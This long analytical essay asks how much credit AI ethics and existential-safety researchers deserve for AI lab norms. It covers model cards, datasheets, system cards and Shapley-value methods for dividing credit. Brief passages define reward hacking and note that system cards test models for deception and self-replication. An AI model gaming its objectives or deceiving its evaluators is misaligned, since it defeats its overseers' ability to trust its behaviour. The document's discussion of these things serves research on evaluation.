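# AI ethics researchers and existential-safety researchers as sources of AI lab norms

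## The two research communities and the practices credited to them

Over the past decade, AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have begun to publish documents on what a model can do and where it fails, review projects before the work goes ahead, and occasionally hold a model back. These practices are lab norms, meaning that AI developers expect them of themselves and each other whether or not a law requires them. Two groups of researchers usually get the credit. The AI ethics community studies fairness, accountability, transparency and the harms that AI does today. The existential-safety community worries mainly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or human extinction. Nobody has settled how much credit each deserves, and some arguments about funding now depend on the answer.

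The two communities are easy to mistake for one. Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing researcher who took leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI, admitted that a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. Häggström (2024) retells the story in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and attributes most of the difference to emphasis. He describes ethics work as dealing with bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and energy use, and safety work as dealing with what happens once an AI is capable enough to compete with humans for control. Häggström places himself mostly on the safety side, but his description of the subject matter seems about right. For a history of lab norms, the more useful differences are where each community came from, who funded it and how its people got inside the companies.

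### The AI ethics community

In December 2014 Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas ran a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Their announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, drew on a review of "big data" that President Obama had ordered that year, which warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it. On the workshop's NeurIPS page, the organizers asked how a classifier (a program that sorts cases into classes, such as "hire" and "reject") can be accurate without discriminatory bias, which formal definitions of fairness are meaningful, and whether there are practical ways to test an existing classifier for compliance with a policy. The last question is about auditing, and they asked it four years before anyone proposed the model card.

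The workshop grew into a conference. For its first meeting, at New York University in February 2018, the organizers expected more than 450 people from computer science, statistics, the social sciences and law (FAccT press release, 2018). Aditya Krishna Menon and Robert Williamson won one of the two paper prizes for working out how much accuracy a classifier gives up for fairness. Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues won the other for a study of a risk-prediction tool that child protection services used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The conference was called FAT* until 2020 and has been called FAccT since. A sister conference, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), also started in 2018. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) counted 1,770 papers at the two conferences by July 2025.

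Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the AI ethics community to critical theory, applied ethics and science and technology studies. Researchers in this tradition tend to attribute harm to the people, data and institutions around a system, which together can perpetuate old inequities at scale. Their remedies therefore include regulating AI and involving affected people in its design, as well as fixing the model.

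The community was connected to the companies largely through funding and jobs. Google, Facebook Research and the software firm H2O.ai helped pay for the 2018 meeting, alongside the MacArthur Foundation and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. According to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares technology companies' funding of academia with the tobacco industry's, Google sponsored all of the first three conferences, and Microsoft and Facebook sponsored two each. In 2019, one of the two general chairs and one of the two program chairs were Microsoft Research staff, according to FAccT's list of its committees.

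Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, think this closeness did damage. Their main example is an audit of Pymetrics, a company that sells software for screening job applicants. Pymetrics let a university team see its source code, which outside auditors can almost never do. But it also funded the team and set the criteria for the audit, and four of the audit paper's eight authors were its employees. The audit is therefore poor evidence of independence but fairly good evidence of a channel between the research community and a company, and a history of lab norms has to consider both readings.

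### The existential-safety community

The existential-safety community is older and started further from the machine-learning mainstream. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* begins its account with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000 and whose writings drew many of today's researchers into the field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the thought experiment of an AI that pursues paperclip production at humanity's expense in a 2003 paper, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a center for the subject at Berkeley in 2016. Most academics ignored this work for a long time. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that they had thought it "very fringe".

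A philosophical worry about superintelligence gives an engineer little to do on Monday morning. Roytburg and Miller credit the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with the translation. It named five problems that a machine-learning researcher could work on:

- negative side effects;
- reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted;
- scalable oversight, or how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check;
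- safe exploration;
- robustness when conditions differ from those in training.

A company would want to solve several of these problems even if it knew nothing of Bostrom's arguments about existential risk, which probably made the agenda easier for companies to adopt.

The community's methods and venues look unusual compared with FAccT's. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes four ways its members develop and spread ideas: web forums together with career advising, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety alone. To study the field, they added papers from 35 labs and from individual researchers to an existing dataset, for a total of 1,780 papers. They excluded blog posts because these seldom have usable metadata.

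FAccT and AIES publish dated proceedings that anyone can search. A count of published papers would miss an idea that began as a forum post or in a conversation at a company, so a history that relies on those papers will probably lean toward the AI ethics community on the question of who came first.

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity where it does the most good, supplied much of the money. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, until recently Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million toward groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried added another large fund, which dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt. Both sums came well after the 2018 proposal for model cards, so neither can explain the earliest norms.

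Safety researchers also entered the companies by a different route. In the early 2010s, people who hoped to build highly intelligent AI for humanity's benefit took research jobs at DeepMind, the London lab that Google later bought, where they had more time and resources to work on alignment (getting an AI to act in accordance with human values) than a university offered. OpenAI later offered similar conditions. Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been "relatively well-insulated" from the commercial side. According to Transformer, researchers had less room for this work from about 2022, when the companies began to sell products in earnest and restrict what staff could publish. Safety researchers therefore spent the formative years as colleagues of the people who trained the models, which gave them chances to influence decisions informally, in ways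 that are hard to document afterwards.

### Documentation, review and release

The norms in dispute fall into three families, and it helps to keep them apart because they need not share a history.

Documentation is what a developer publishes about a model or a dataset. The clearest example is the model card, a short structured document on a trained model's intended use, test results and limits. The card for a face-recognition program might list its error rates separately for men and women and for darker and lighter skin, so that a buyer can see which groups it makes more errors on.

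Review means that people who can change or stop a project examine it before it goes ahead. Suppose a sales team wants to supply face recognition to a police force. A committee elsewhere in the company reads the proposal, asks what happens to people the program misidentifies, and either refuses the contract or attaches conditions. Much internal checking has another purpose. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through research papers before publication, and said that most comments from outside the research team concerned how the company would look. Such a process has the form of review, but it is hard to count as an ethics or safety norm because its purpose is to protect the company's reputation.

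Release practices concern who gets a model, when, and in what form. In a staged release, a developer publishes a model in steps. It might first publish a small version of a text generator, watch how people misuse it for some months, and only then decide whether to publish the larger one.

Some newer practices draw on more than one family. A frontier safety framework is a developer's written policy that ties capability thresholds to required safeguards. The developer tests a model, someone reviews the results, and the release depends on the outcome. The tests may well come from one community and the paperwork from the other, so practices like this often have no single inventor.

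### Why the credit is disputed

Who originated these practices matters outside the two communities because people use the history in a present-day argument. According to that argument, a few people began working on AI safety long before the danger was pressing, and AI companies behave better today because they did, so early work on another neglected problem should help in the same way. In *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, guneyulasturker (2025) applies this precedent to the welfare of AI systems, which the writer sees as a field at a similar early stage. The writer also judges that effective altruists did "a pretty good job overall" of building the safety field and points to the growing number of people in it.

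Headcount, however, measures only input. The precedent would be persuasive if there were evidence that the early work changed what companies do, and lab norms are the obvious place to look for it. But if a practice came from fairness researchers, and labs would have adopted it even if the existential-safety community had never existed, then it cannot support the case for early safety work, however valuable the practice is. How to judge what would have happened otherwise and how to divide credit when both communities contributed are separate problems.

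Ethics researchers have the opposite complaint, that others took up their work without acknowledging it or without the parts that mattered. The evidence for the two versions differs a good deal.

The first complaint is about companies. Young and colleagues cite Greene, Hoffmann and Stark's fear that firms have "heard but transformed" the community's criticisms, turning political objections into technical repairs. In *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), Laufer and colleagues surveyed 60 of the conference's authors, reviewers and organizers, and one participant warned that industry could easily "adopt (or co-opt)" parts of the work in ways that barely help the people affected. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Lazar and Nelson object that the major companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems.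 None of this shows that safety researchers did anything wrong, because a company can borrow from one community and hire from the other without either community having taken credit for the other's ideas.

The second version does concern the researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when the two fields share venues without engaging in depth, one may "rediscover" the other's concepts and never cite them. They say the arrangement can encourage this, but they don't claim that it happened with any particular lab norm. Transformer reports a related complaint from language-processing researchers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) reinvent existing methods. That complaint is about technique and comes from a different academic field. It makes the charge of uncited borrowing more believable as a pattern, but only the history of each practice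 can show whether the charge holds for documentation, review or release.

### The objection that there are no two sides

One could reject the whole comparison. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argue that "ethics" against "safety" is a false binary, a pair of stereotypes that press coverage, open letters and social media have turned into camps. They point out that the labels are poor ones. Effective altruism is a position in moral philosophy, so concern about extinction is also an ethical concern, and a biased system used by the police is a safety matter for the people it misjudges. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine a definition under which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. Most of what FAccT publishes would qualify. They argue, however, that safety researchers and organizations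 often think and talk about their field in ways that do not fit this definition.

Bristow and colleagues also give substantive reasons against dividing the debate into two camps. Members of both groups think that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and they back many of the same policies. People also combine views in ways that neither stereotype predicts, for example on whether openly available models will pose a serious risk. The debate involves far more than two parties, including security professionals, open-source developers, regulators and people who want AI development to go faster.

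Most of this is correct, and it rules out sorting individuals into teams and adding up each team's achievements, but not asking where a practice came from. Bristow and colleagues themselves say that the two communities, so far as they are coherent, grew out of different disciplines and in many cases have not substantively interacted. They also keep a pair of capitalized labels for convenience. The labels are safe enough if they describe the origin of a practice. A norm has an ethics origin if it came out of work on fairness, accountability, transparency or present harms, and a safety origin if it came out of work on catastrophic risk. A norm can have both origins, as can the person who proposed it, and such people are common. Roytburg and Miller's main finding is that the two communities seldom write together, yet they classed 2,328 of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers as mixed,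 though their method, keyword matching, is crude.

Labeling practices by their origin does not answer one of the objection's points, that more than two groups were involved. Some credit for lab norms may also belong to employees who organized against their own companies' contracts, computer-security researchers with their customs for disclosing flaws, biologists who worried about publishing dangerous results, the boards that approve research on human subjects, and lawyers who feared product-liability suits. Any credit due to them reduces the share left for the two research communities.

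## How credit for a shared practice can be divided

Credit for a practice that AI labs share, such as publishing model cards, can be divided according to who proposed it first, who got a company to adopt it, who contributed its current content, or what would have been missing without each contributor. Two historians who agree on every date and document can still divide the credit differently because they use different measures.

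### Priority, adoption and content

Priority, meaning who proposed a practice first, is the easiest basis for credit to check, because papers carry dates. But it gives a proposal nobody read as much credit as one that changed an industry, and the result depends heavily on how the practice is described. The organizers of the 2014 fairness workshop were already asking about "testing a system for discrimination", while "publishing a short card of test results" dates to 2018. Someone who favors a candidate can often find a description under which that candidate came first.

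Giving credit to whoever persuaded a company to change its practice avoids rewarding proposals that nobody read, but it tends to make the last person to act look like the only one who mattered. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives an example from public health. A government builds vaccination clinics that too few people use, then a charity sends out reminders and attendance goes up. If credit goes to the last to act, the charity gets credit for the whole increase. Had the charity been ready first and the government built the clinics later, the government would get the credit by the same reasoning, even though each would have done the same work.

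According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, a person who sets a harm in motion can escape liability if somebody else later intervenes, but only if the later person acted independently of any motive the first supplied. By analogy, if a manager introduces a documentation rule because she read a fairness paper, the paper's authors still share the credit, but not if she had the idea on her own.

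To measure content, one compares an early proposal with a current document and looks for headings that survive. An odd or very specific match is good evidence that the document descends from the proposal, but an obvious match is weak evidence, since almost every product description includes the product's purpose. Headings can also remain after they stop serving their purpose, which is roughly what Greene, Hoffmann and Stark feared when they wrote about companies that hear a criticism and transform it. A decision to withhold a model may leave no document to compare.

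### But-for credit

None of these measures shows whether a contributor made a difference. Lawyers test for that by asking whether the victim would have been harmed as she was but for the defendant's action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. The test gives a yes or no, but dividing credit requires an amount. A contributor's but-for credit is therefore the value of the outcome with everyone present minus its value with that contributor removed.

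Suppose a lab publishes a report on each new model, and somebody can score how much good the practice does. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Who contributed | Value of the practice |
|---|---|
| Neither community | 0 |
| Ethics alone | 40 |
| Safety alone | 20 |
| Both | 100 |

Without the ethics community, the value falls from 100 to 20, so its but-for credit is 100 − 20 = 80. Without the safety community, the value falls to 40, so its but-for credit is 100 − 40 = 60. The two credits add up to 140, which is more than the practice's total value of 100.

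Separately, the communities could produce 40 + 20 = 60. The other 40 appears only when both contribute, perhaps because the report combines one community's format with the other's tests. The excess arises because each community's but-for credit includes all of that 40. Each could therefore truthfully tell its funders that most of the value would disappear without its work.

One could instead credit each community with what it added when it arrived, but then an accident of timing would decide which community looks more important. Ethics would get 40 and safety 60 if ethics came first, while ethics would get 80 and safety 20 if safety came first.

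### The Shapley value

In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), the mathematician Lloyd Shapley defined each contributor's value as the average of what it adds on arrival when contributors arrive in a random order, with every order equally likely. Averaging removes the effect of who happens to arrive first. With two contributors, there are only two possible orders.

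| Order of arrival | Ethics adds | Safety adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics, then safety | 40 | 100 − 40 = 60 |
| Safety, then ethics | 100 − 20 = 80 | 20 |
| Average | (40 + 80) / 2 = 60 | (60 + 20) / 2 = 40 |

The Shapley values are 60 and 40, which sum to 100. Each community gets credit for what it could have produced alone, plus half of the 40 that the two could only produce together.

Shapley's rule divides the joint part equally. One could instead divide it in proportion to what each community could do alone, which would give about 67 and 33. The case for Shapley's rule is that only it has all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing, and the credit for two separate outcomes taken together equals the sum of the credit for each. The proportional rule lacks the last property,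 which is called additivity.

Additivity is useful for studying lab norms because it lets a historian work out credit for documentation and release separately and add the results, without a general theory of who made AI labs behave well. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses the Shapley value to measure degrees of responsibility, relates additivity to consistency, meaning that responsibility should not shrink when the outcome in question grows. Additivity is more a convenience than a principle of justice, though, and a reader who prefers 67 and 33 is not making a mistake.

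### When either community would have been enough

If either community alone would instead have produced the full 100, removing one still leaves 100. But-for credit is then 100 − 100 = 0 for each, even though the practice is worth 100. Under Shapley's rule, a community adds 100 if it arrives first and 0 if it arrives second, so each gets (100 + 0) / 2 = 50. Sempere makes the same point with calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at roughly the same time. Either would have invented it without the other, so but-for credit gives both nothing, while the Shapley value gives each half.

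Courts have had to deal with overdetermined outcomes like this. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance UK Ltd* (2021), the UK Supreme Court considered policies that covered business losses from cases of disease near the premises, typically within 25 miles. The insurers argued that the local cases had not caused the loss, because the government would have imposed national restrictions in March 2020 even if any one such area had been free of Covid-19. The judges agreed that it probably would have, but still found against the insurers. They compared the situation to 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No single person's push was necessary, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody destroyed the bus.

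Many lab norms may resemble the bus case more than the calculus case, since a company that starts to publish reports could be responding to academics, journalists, regulators and its own staff at once. But the judgment is only a partial guide, because the court had to decide whether local cases were a cause at all. When the insurers proposed weighing them against cases elsewhere, the judges rejected the idea as unworkable and unreasonable, according to the UK Supreme Court's press summary (2021).

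In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) propose a way to divide blame among the members of a group. In their example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects plenty of others to overfish, so his own choice makes almost no difference, and individually he is almost blameless. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore first assign blame to the group, assigning more if its members could have coordinated more easily, and then use the Shapley value to divide that blame among individuals.

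It seems better to reserve equal shares of credit for contributors who actually did something, and to say separately how soon somebody else would have done similar work. Sempere's examples blur this condition. In one, a charity promotes iodized salt, but another organization would have taken its place. Sempere gives the charity half the credit, and the other half presumably goes to the organization that did nothing. The law distinguishes people who contributed to a harm from people who would otherwise have caused it. If two fires merge and burn down a house, whoever set either one is liable. If the first fire destroys the house before the second arrives, only the person who set the first is liable. Likewise, if ethics researchers gave a company its model reports and safety researchers would have proposed something similar two years later, the safety community has not earned half the credit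 for the reports.

Equal shares also do not reflect how much each contributor did. In *Responsibility and blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) measure responsibility by how close an action comes to being critical to the result. They concede that this measure assigns a responsibility of one half to each of two people who dump unequal loads, one of them 900 pounds. The Shapley value also gives equal shares whenever either load would have been enough by itself. Comparing content can show the difference in contributions, for example that one community supplied nine headings of a report and the other supplied one.

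But-for credit is still the right measure for some purposes, even though the shares may not add up to 100. One such purpose is using AI safety as a precedent for funding other neglected problems. Donors need to know whether the funding made a difference, and a Shapley value can be 50 even when the same result would have happened without spending anything.

Sempere disagrees and argues that donors should maximize their Shapley value. Suppose two donors with $1,000 each can jointly fund a project worth 15, or each fund a separate project worth 10. Each would get but-for credit of 15 for the joint project, so both choose it, and the world gets 15 instead of 20. Sempere is right about this case, where both decisions are still open. But once one donor has irrevocably paid into the joint project, the other should choose by the difference she makes, not by her share of the credit. Her Shapley value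 for the joint project is only 7.5, but completing it adds 15, while funding the separate project adds 10.

### Who counts as a contributor

In the first example, if commercial or legal demand alone would have produced 10, because some customers insist on documentation, then 90 is left to divide. Ethics adds 40 − 10 = 30 if it arrives first and 100 − 20 = 80 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is (30 + 80) / 2 = 55. Safety adds 20 − 10 = 10 if it arrives first and 100 − 40 = 60 if it arrives second, so its value is (10 + 60) / 2 = 35.

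This calculation treats demand as a fixed background. Suppose instead that no company would adopt anything without some demand for it, so the communities' work adds nothing until demand is present. Demand is then a third contributor, and ethics, safety and demand can come in six possible orders. Demand adds 10 in the two orders where it comes first, 40 when it follows ethics alone, 20 when it follows safety alone, and 100 in the two orders where it comes last. Its average is (10 + 10 + 40 + 20 + 100 + 100) / 6, or 46.7. The average for ethics drops to 31.7 and the average for safety to 21.7, although neither community has done anything different.

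Splitting a contributor into parts also changes the result. In a version of Sempere's vaccination example, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government is treated as a single body, but only about 45,000 if it is treated as ten agencies, all of them necessary. Similarly, for lab norms, counting the ethics community as two groups, academics and employee organizers, both necessary to its contribution, would raise its combined share in the first example from 60 to about 67.

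Including the labs in the calculation would have a larger effect. Sempere considers an organization with one vacancy, which produces 100 units of value if filled, and three qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. The organization gets credit for 75 units and each applicant for about 8. An AI lab is in a similar position to the organization, because only the lab can adopt a lab norm, while several groups might have supplied the idea. The labs could easily get most of the credit for the norms they adopt.

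No list of contributors is neutral, so the best an analyst can do is fix the list before seeing the result and state what is on it. A comparison of two research communities can reasonably treat the companies and their customers as the setting and leave them off the list. The resulting shares apply only to that comparison, so a share of 55 does not mean 55 percent of everything that caused the practice.

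### Values that nobody can observe

Historical evidence can supply at most one of the four numbers in the example, the value with both communities present, because nobody can rerun the 2010s without FAccT. The judges in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance UK Ltd* worried about "intractable counterfactual questions" even in a dispute over one epidemic and one government's response. The history of lab norms involves many companies over a decade. Friedenberg and Halpern concede that a full causal model of how a group might have coordinated may be impossible to describe. Any exact percentage for the ethics or safety share of a real norm is therefore a guess.

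But ranking two communities only requires judging which would have produced more without the other, because the gap between their Shapley values always equals the gap between what each would have produced alone. In the example, the Shapley values are 60 and 40 and the amounts produced alone are 40 and 20, so both gaps are 20. A range of estimates also gives a range of shares. If ethics alone would have produced 40 and safety alone anything from 0 to 40, the ethics share lies between 50 and 70. A company that adopted a practice when nobody from the safety community worked there or advised it gives a rough idea of what ethics could do alone.

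A harder problem is that the two communities do not quite measure value on the same scale. Shapley warned that giving each group of players a single figure implies that all the players do. A fairness researcher may care most about a report's error rates for different groups, while a safety researcher may care most about its tests of whether a model helps with weapons. Recording the two kinds of benefit separately is probably better than inventing a way to convert one into the other.

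If nobody reads a report or acts on it, its value is 0 and there is no net credit to share. Individual shares can still differ from zero, so the method can represent complaints about co-opted ideas. Suppose a report would be worth 40 as ethics researchers designed it, but a company's communications staff turn it into advertising worth 0. The researchers add 40 if they arrive first and 0 if they arrive second, so their share is the average, 20. The staff add 0 if they arrive first and −40 if they arrive second, so their share is −20.

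Blame for a harmful practice can be divided in the same way as credit. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy and publish GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI built, when a single copy is enough to do all the damage. Each copier's but-for blame is zero, because the other nine would have done it anyway, but under Shapley's rule each bears a tenth of the blame. A community that claims credit for safety reviews should also accept a share of the blame if a review gives false reassurance and a dangerous model is released. Tracing a practice to its source does not show whether the practice is good.

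### What the evidence has to answer

The histories of particular norms cannot fill in a table of values, but they can establish facts on which any plausible table would depend.

- When did each community propose the practice, and when did a company adopt it? A proposal cannot have caused something that already existed.
- Does the company, or somebody who worked on the practice, explicitly cite the earlier proposal? A citation is good evidence against independent invention. Its absence proves less, because companies have little reason to footnote their policies.
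- Which fields or procedures match an earlier proposal, and are they specific enough to rule out coincidence?
- Who made the decision, by name, and which community had they worked in? Ethics researchers may have designed a practice that a safety researcher then pushed through, or the reverse.
- Did the practice survive when it became expensive, for instance when a competitor was about to release a model or a large customer objected? If the company dropped it at that point, the practice was worth less than the paperwork suggested. If it survived, whoever defended it deserves some of the credit, even if they had no part in inventing it.

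## Documentation: from model cards and datasheets to system cards

Documentation is the disputed norm whose origins are best recorded. In 2018 two overlapping groups of fairness researchers proposed standard forms, the datasheet for describing datasets and the model card for describing trained models. AI labs now publish a much longer document, the system card, with their largest models. It covers the deployed system's risks, tests and safeguards. The forms and the system cards are public, so anyone can compare them heading by heading.

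### Datasheets for datasets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that the data used to train and test models come with a datasheet, as every electronic component does. A component's datasheet lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Circuit designers need this information because a small flaw in one part can disrupt a whole system. The paper also drew on medicine, where trials without a diverse group of participants had led to drugs that were more dangerous or less effective for people of some ages, sexes and races.

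Their form has more than 50 questions in seven groups, which roughly follow the life of a dataset:

- Motivation: who made the dataset, why, and who paid for it.
- Composition: what it contains, what is missing, and whether it identifies individuals or subpopulations.
- Collection: how the creators got the data, whether the people in it consented, and how much any crowdworkers earned.
- Preprocessing, cleaning and labeling: what the creators changed, and whether they kept the raw data.
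- Uses: which tasks the dataset suits and which it does not.
- Distribution: who receives it and under what license.
- Maintenance: who corrects errors, and how long anyone may keep personal data.

Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, and they opposed automating the answers because the questions were partly meant to make people think. They spent about a year revising the form and tested it with product teams at two large US technology companies. An early version had a section called "Legal and Ethical Considerations", but the teams tended to avoid those questions when they were grouped together, so Gebru and colleagues deleted the section and moved its questions to the stages of work where they arose. A missing ethics heading in a later document is therefore poor evidence that the ethics content was removed.

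### The model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea from data to models that October. Eight of its nine authors worked at Google, and Gebru was an author of both papers. Part of their complaint was that researchers kept finding systematic errors in commercial systems only after companies had put them to use. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face-recognition software failed to detect her face. She and Gebru later tested three commercial gender classifiers, which made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men but misclassified up to 33 percent of darker-skinned women.

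Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to publish such results at release, in a record of one or two pages with nine sections:

1. Model details: the developer, date, version, type of model, license and a contact.
2. Intended use: the purposes and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope.
3. Factors: the groups of people, instruments (a type of camera, say) and environments that could change the results.
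4. Metrics: which measures the developer chose, and why.
5. Evaluation data: which datasets the developer tested the model on, and why those.
6. Training data: ideally the same detail as for the evaluation data.
7. Quantitative analyses: the results for each factor, and for combinations such as age and gender.
8. Ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible harms, mitigations and especially fraught uses.
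9. Caveats and recommendations: anything else a user should know, such as groups missing from the tests.

The most distinctive part is the disaggregated evaluation, in which developers report results separately for different groups or conditions. An average can hide a high error rate in a small group. If a program errs on 5 percent of 900 people and 25 percent of another 100, its overall error rate is only 7 percent.

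The paper's first worked example is a program that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. Mitchell and colleagues reported four error rates by age and gender:

- the false positive rate, or the share of unsmiling faces that the program labels as smiling;
- the false negative rate, or the share of smiling faces that it misses;
- the false discovery rate, or the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong;
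- the false omission rate, or the share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong.

Many of the older men whom the program labeled as smiling were not smiling, and this false discovery rate was much higher for them than for other groups. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate.

Reporting four rates is useful because a detector can perform equally well for two groups by some rates and much worse for one group by another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector catches 90 percent of smiles and wrongly flags 10 percent of unsmiling faces in every group. Among 100 young women, 60 of them smiling, it flags 54 real smiles and 4 false ones, so about 7 percent of its "smiling" labels are wrong. Among 100 older men, 20 of them smiling, it flags 18 real smiles and 8 false ones, so about 31 percent of the labels are wrong.

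The example card also lacks a breakdown by race or skin type, the kind that had exposed flaws in commercial face classifiers, because the celebrity photographs carried no such labels. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged this under caveats, the card's section for such limitations.

Their other example is a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. They tested its first and fifth versions on template sentences filled in with different identity terms. The first version did badly on sentences containing "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual". The fifth, after work to reduce the bias, treated the terms more equally. A single average score for each version would have shown little about which groups the first one had harmed.

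Mitchell and colleagues let developers withhold some information. They accepted that full information on training data might not be possible in practice and asked only for basics, such as how the data was distributed across groups. They also wrote that the section on model details did not require developers to reveal proprietary techniques. Their own model card for a toxicity classifier lists the training data as proprietary.

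### Other proposals from the same year

Other researchers proposed similar documentation around the same time. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets, in which a developer might record the native language or social background of the people who labeled the text. Another group proposed a "nutrition label" for datasets. In August 2018, two months before the model card, IBM researchers proposed factsheets to increase trust in AI services. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) points out that such a service may combine many models trained on different datasets, so the IBM researchers were already trying to document more than a single model.

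Given how many similar proposals appeared in one year, some kind of model documentation would probably have emerged even if Mitchell and colleagues had never written theirs. This reduces the credit their paper deserves for causing the practice. It reduces the AI ethics community's credit much less, because most of the likely substitutes also came from people working on bias and transparency. IBM's proposal is the hardest to attribute to that community, since a company that sells AI services has a commercial reason to want customers to trust those services.

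### How the labs took up the forms

By January 2020, according to Gebru and colleagues, product teams at Microsoft, Google and IBM were piloting datasheets, and Google had released a shorter version, the data card, with its Open Images dataset. OpenAI published model cards for GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, both crediting Mitchell and colleagues. DeepMind's 2021 paper on the language model Gopher and Google's 2022 paper on PaLM each included a model card and a datasheet. Smaller developers used model cards too, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzes some 32,000 cards.

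The system card has a different origin from the model card and the datasheet. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) credit Meta with formalizing the concept, based on the argument that the risk lies in the whole system, from data to finished product, and not just in the model. Meta went on to publish 22 system cards, mainly on how Facebook and Instagram rank content. They explain to ordinary users which signals affect the ranking and what users can control. Neither Meta's concept nor these cards have much to do with catastrophic risk.

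OpenAI then applied the idea to systems that generate content. Fakier's *System Cards Go Hard* suggests that the first system card of this type may have been the one for the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, though Meta's researchers were already using the term. In March 2023, OpenAI published the *GPT-4 System Card*, for the language model it had finished training the previous August. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges "inspiration from the concepts of model cards and system cards" and cites Mitchell and colleagues, Meta's announcement of its system cards, and its own document on DALL-E 2. This is strong evidence of borrowing, because OpenAI had no obligation to name its sources.

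Anthropic called its 2023 document on Claude 2 a model card and cited Mitchell and colleagues for the term. It has since switched to "system card", though not consistently. In the changelog to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, one entry corrects "model card" to "system card", and another, four days later, refers to the "Opus 4.5 model card". If Anthropic's staff use the names interchangeably, historians can infer little from the change of name about whether the content changed.

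### The 2018 template against two system cards

The last column of the table compares the 2018 template with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only vetted users can access Mythos 5.1 directly.

| Field | 2018 template | GPT-4, 2023 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 2026 | Result by 2026 |
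|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 to 2 pages | About 60 pages | More than 200 pages | Changed |
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, license, contact | Two versions compared; training in outline | Developer, date, two configurations, knowledge cutoff, contact | Inherited |
| Intended use | Purposes, users, out-of-scope uses | Mainly prohibited uses | Usage policy, blocked tasks, vetted access | Changed |
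| Factors | Groups, instruments, environments | No separate field | No separate field | Dropped |
| Metrics | Measures, thresholds, uncertainty | With each test | With each test | Inherited |
| Evaluation data | Datasets and reasons for choosing them | Red-team prompts, internal sets, some public benchmarks | Dozens of named benchmarks, internal tests | Changed |
| Training data | Same detail as evaluation data, or at least the distribution over groups | General sources, some filtering | General sources, crawler rules, cleaning | Changed |
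| Quantitative analyses | Results by group and combination of groups | Mostly one rate per model | Mostly organized by benchmark; separate headings for bias and languages | Changed |
| Ethical considerations | One section | Spread over 12 risk categories | Spread over several chapters | Changed |
| Caveats | One section | Throughout | Throughout | Inherited |
| Data workers' pay | In the datasheet only | Footnote | Short section | Inherited from datasheets |
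| Dangerous-capability tests | None | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI research | New |
| Tests for deception | None | One anecdote | Many, in a 49-page chapter | New |
| Threshold findings | None | None | One weapons threshold met, a higher one not | New |
| Outside testers | Suggested as a separate tool | More than 50 experts | METR and others | New |
| Model welfare | None | None | 27 pages | New |

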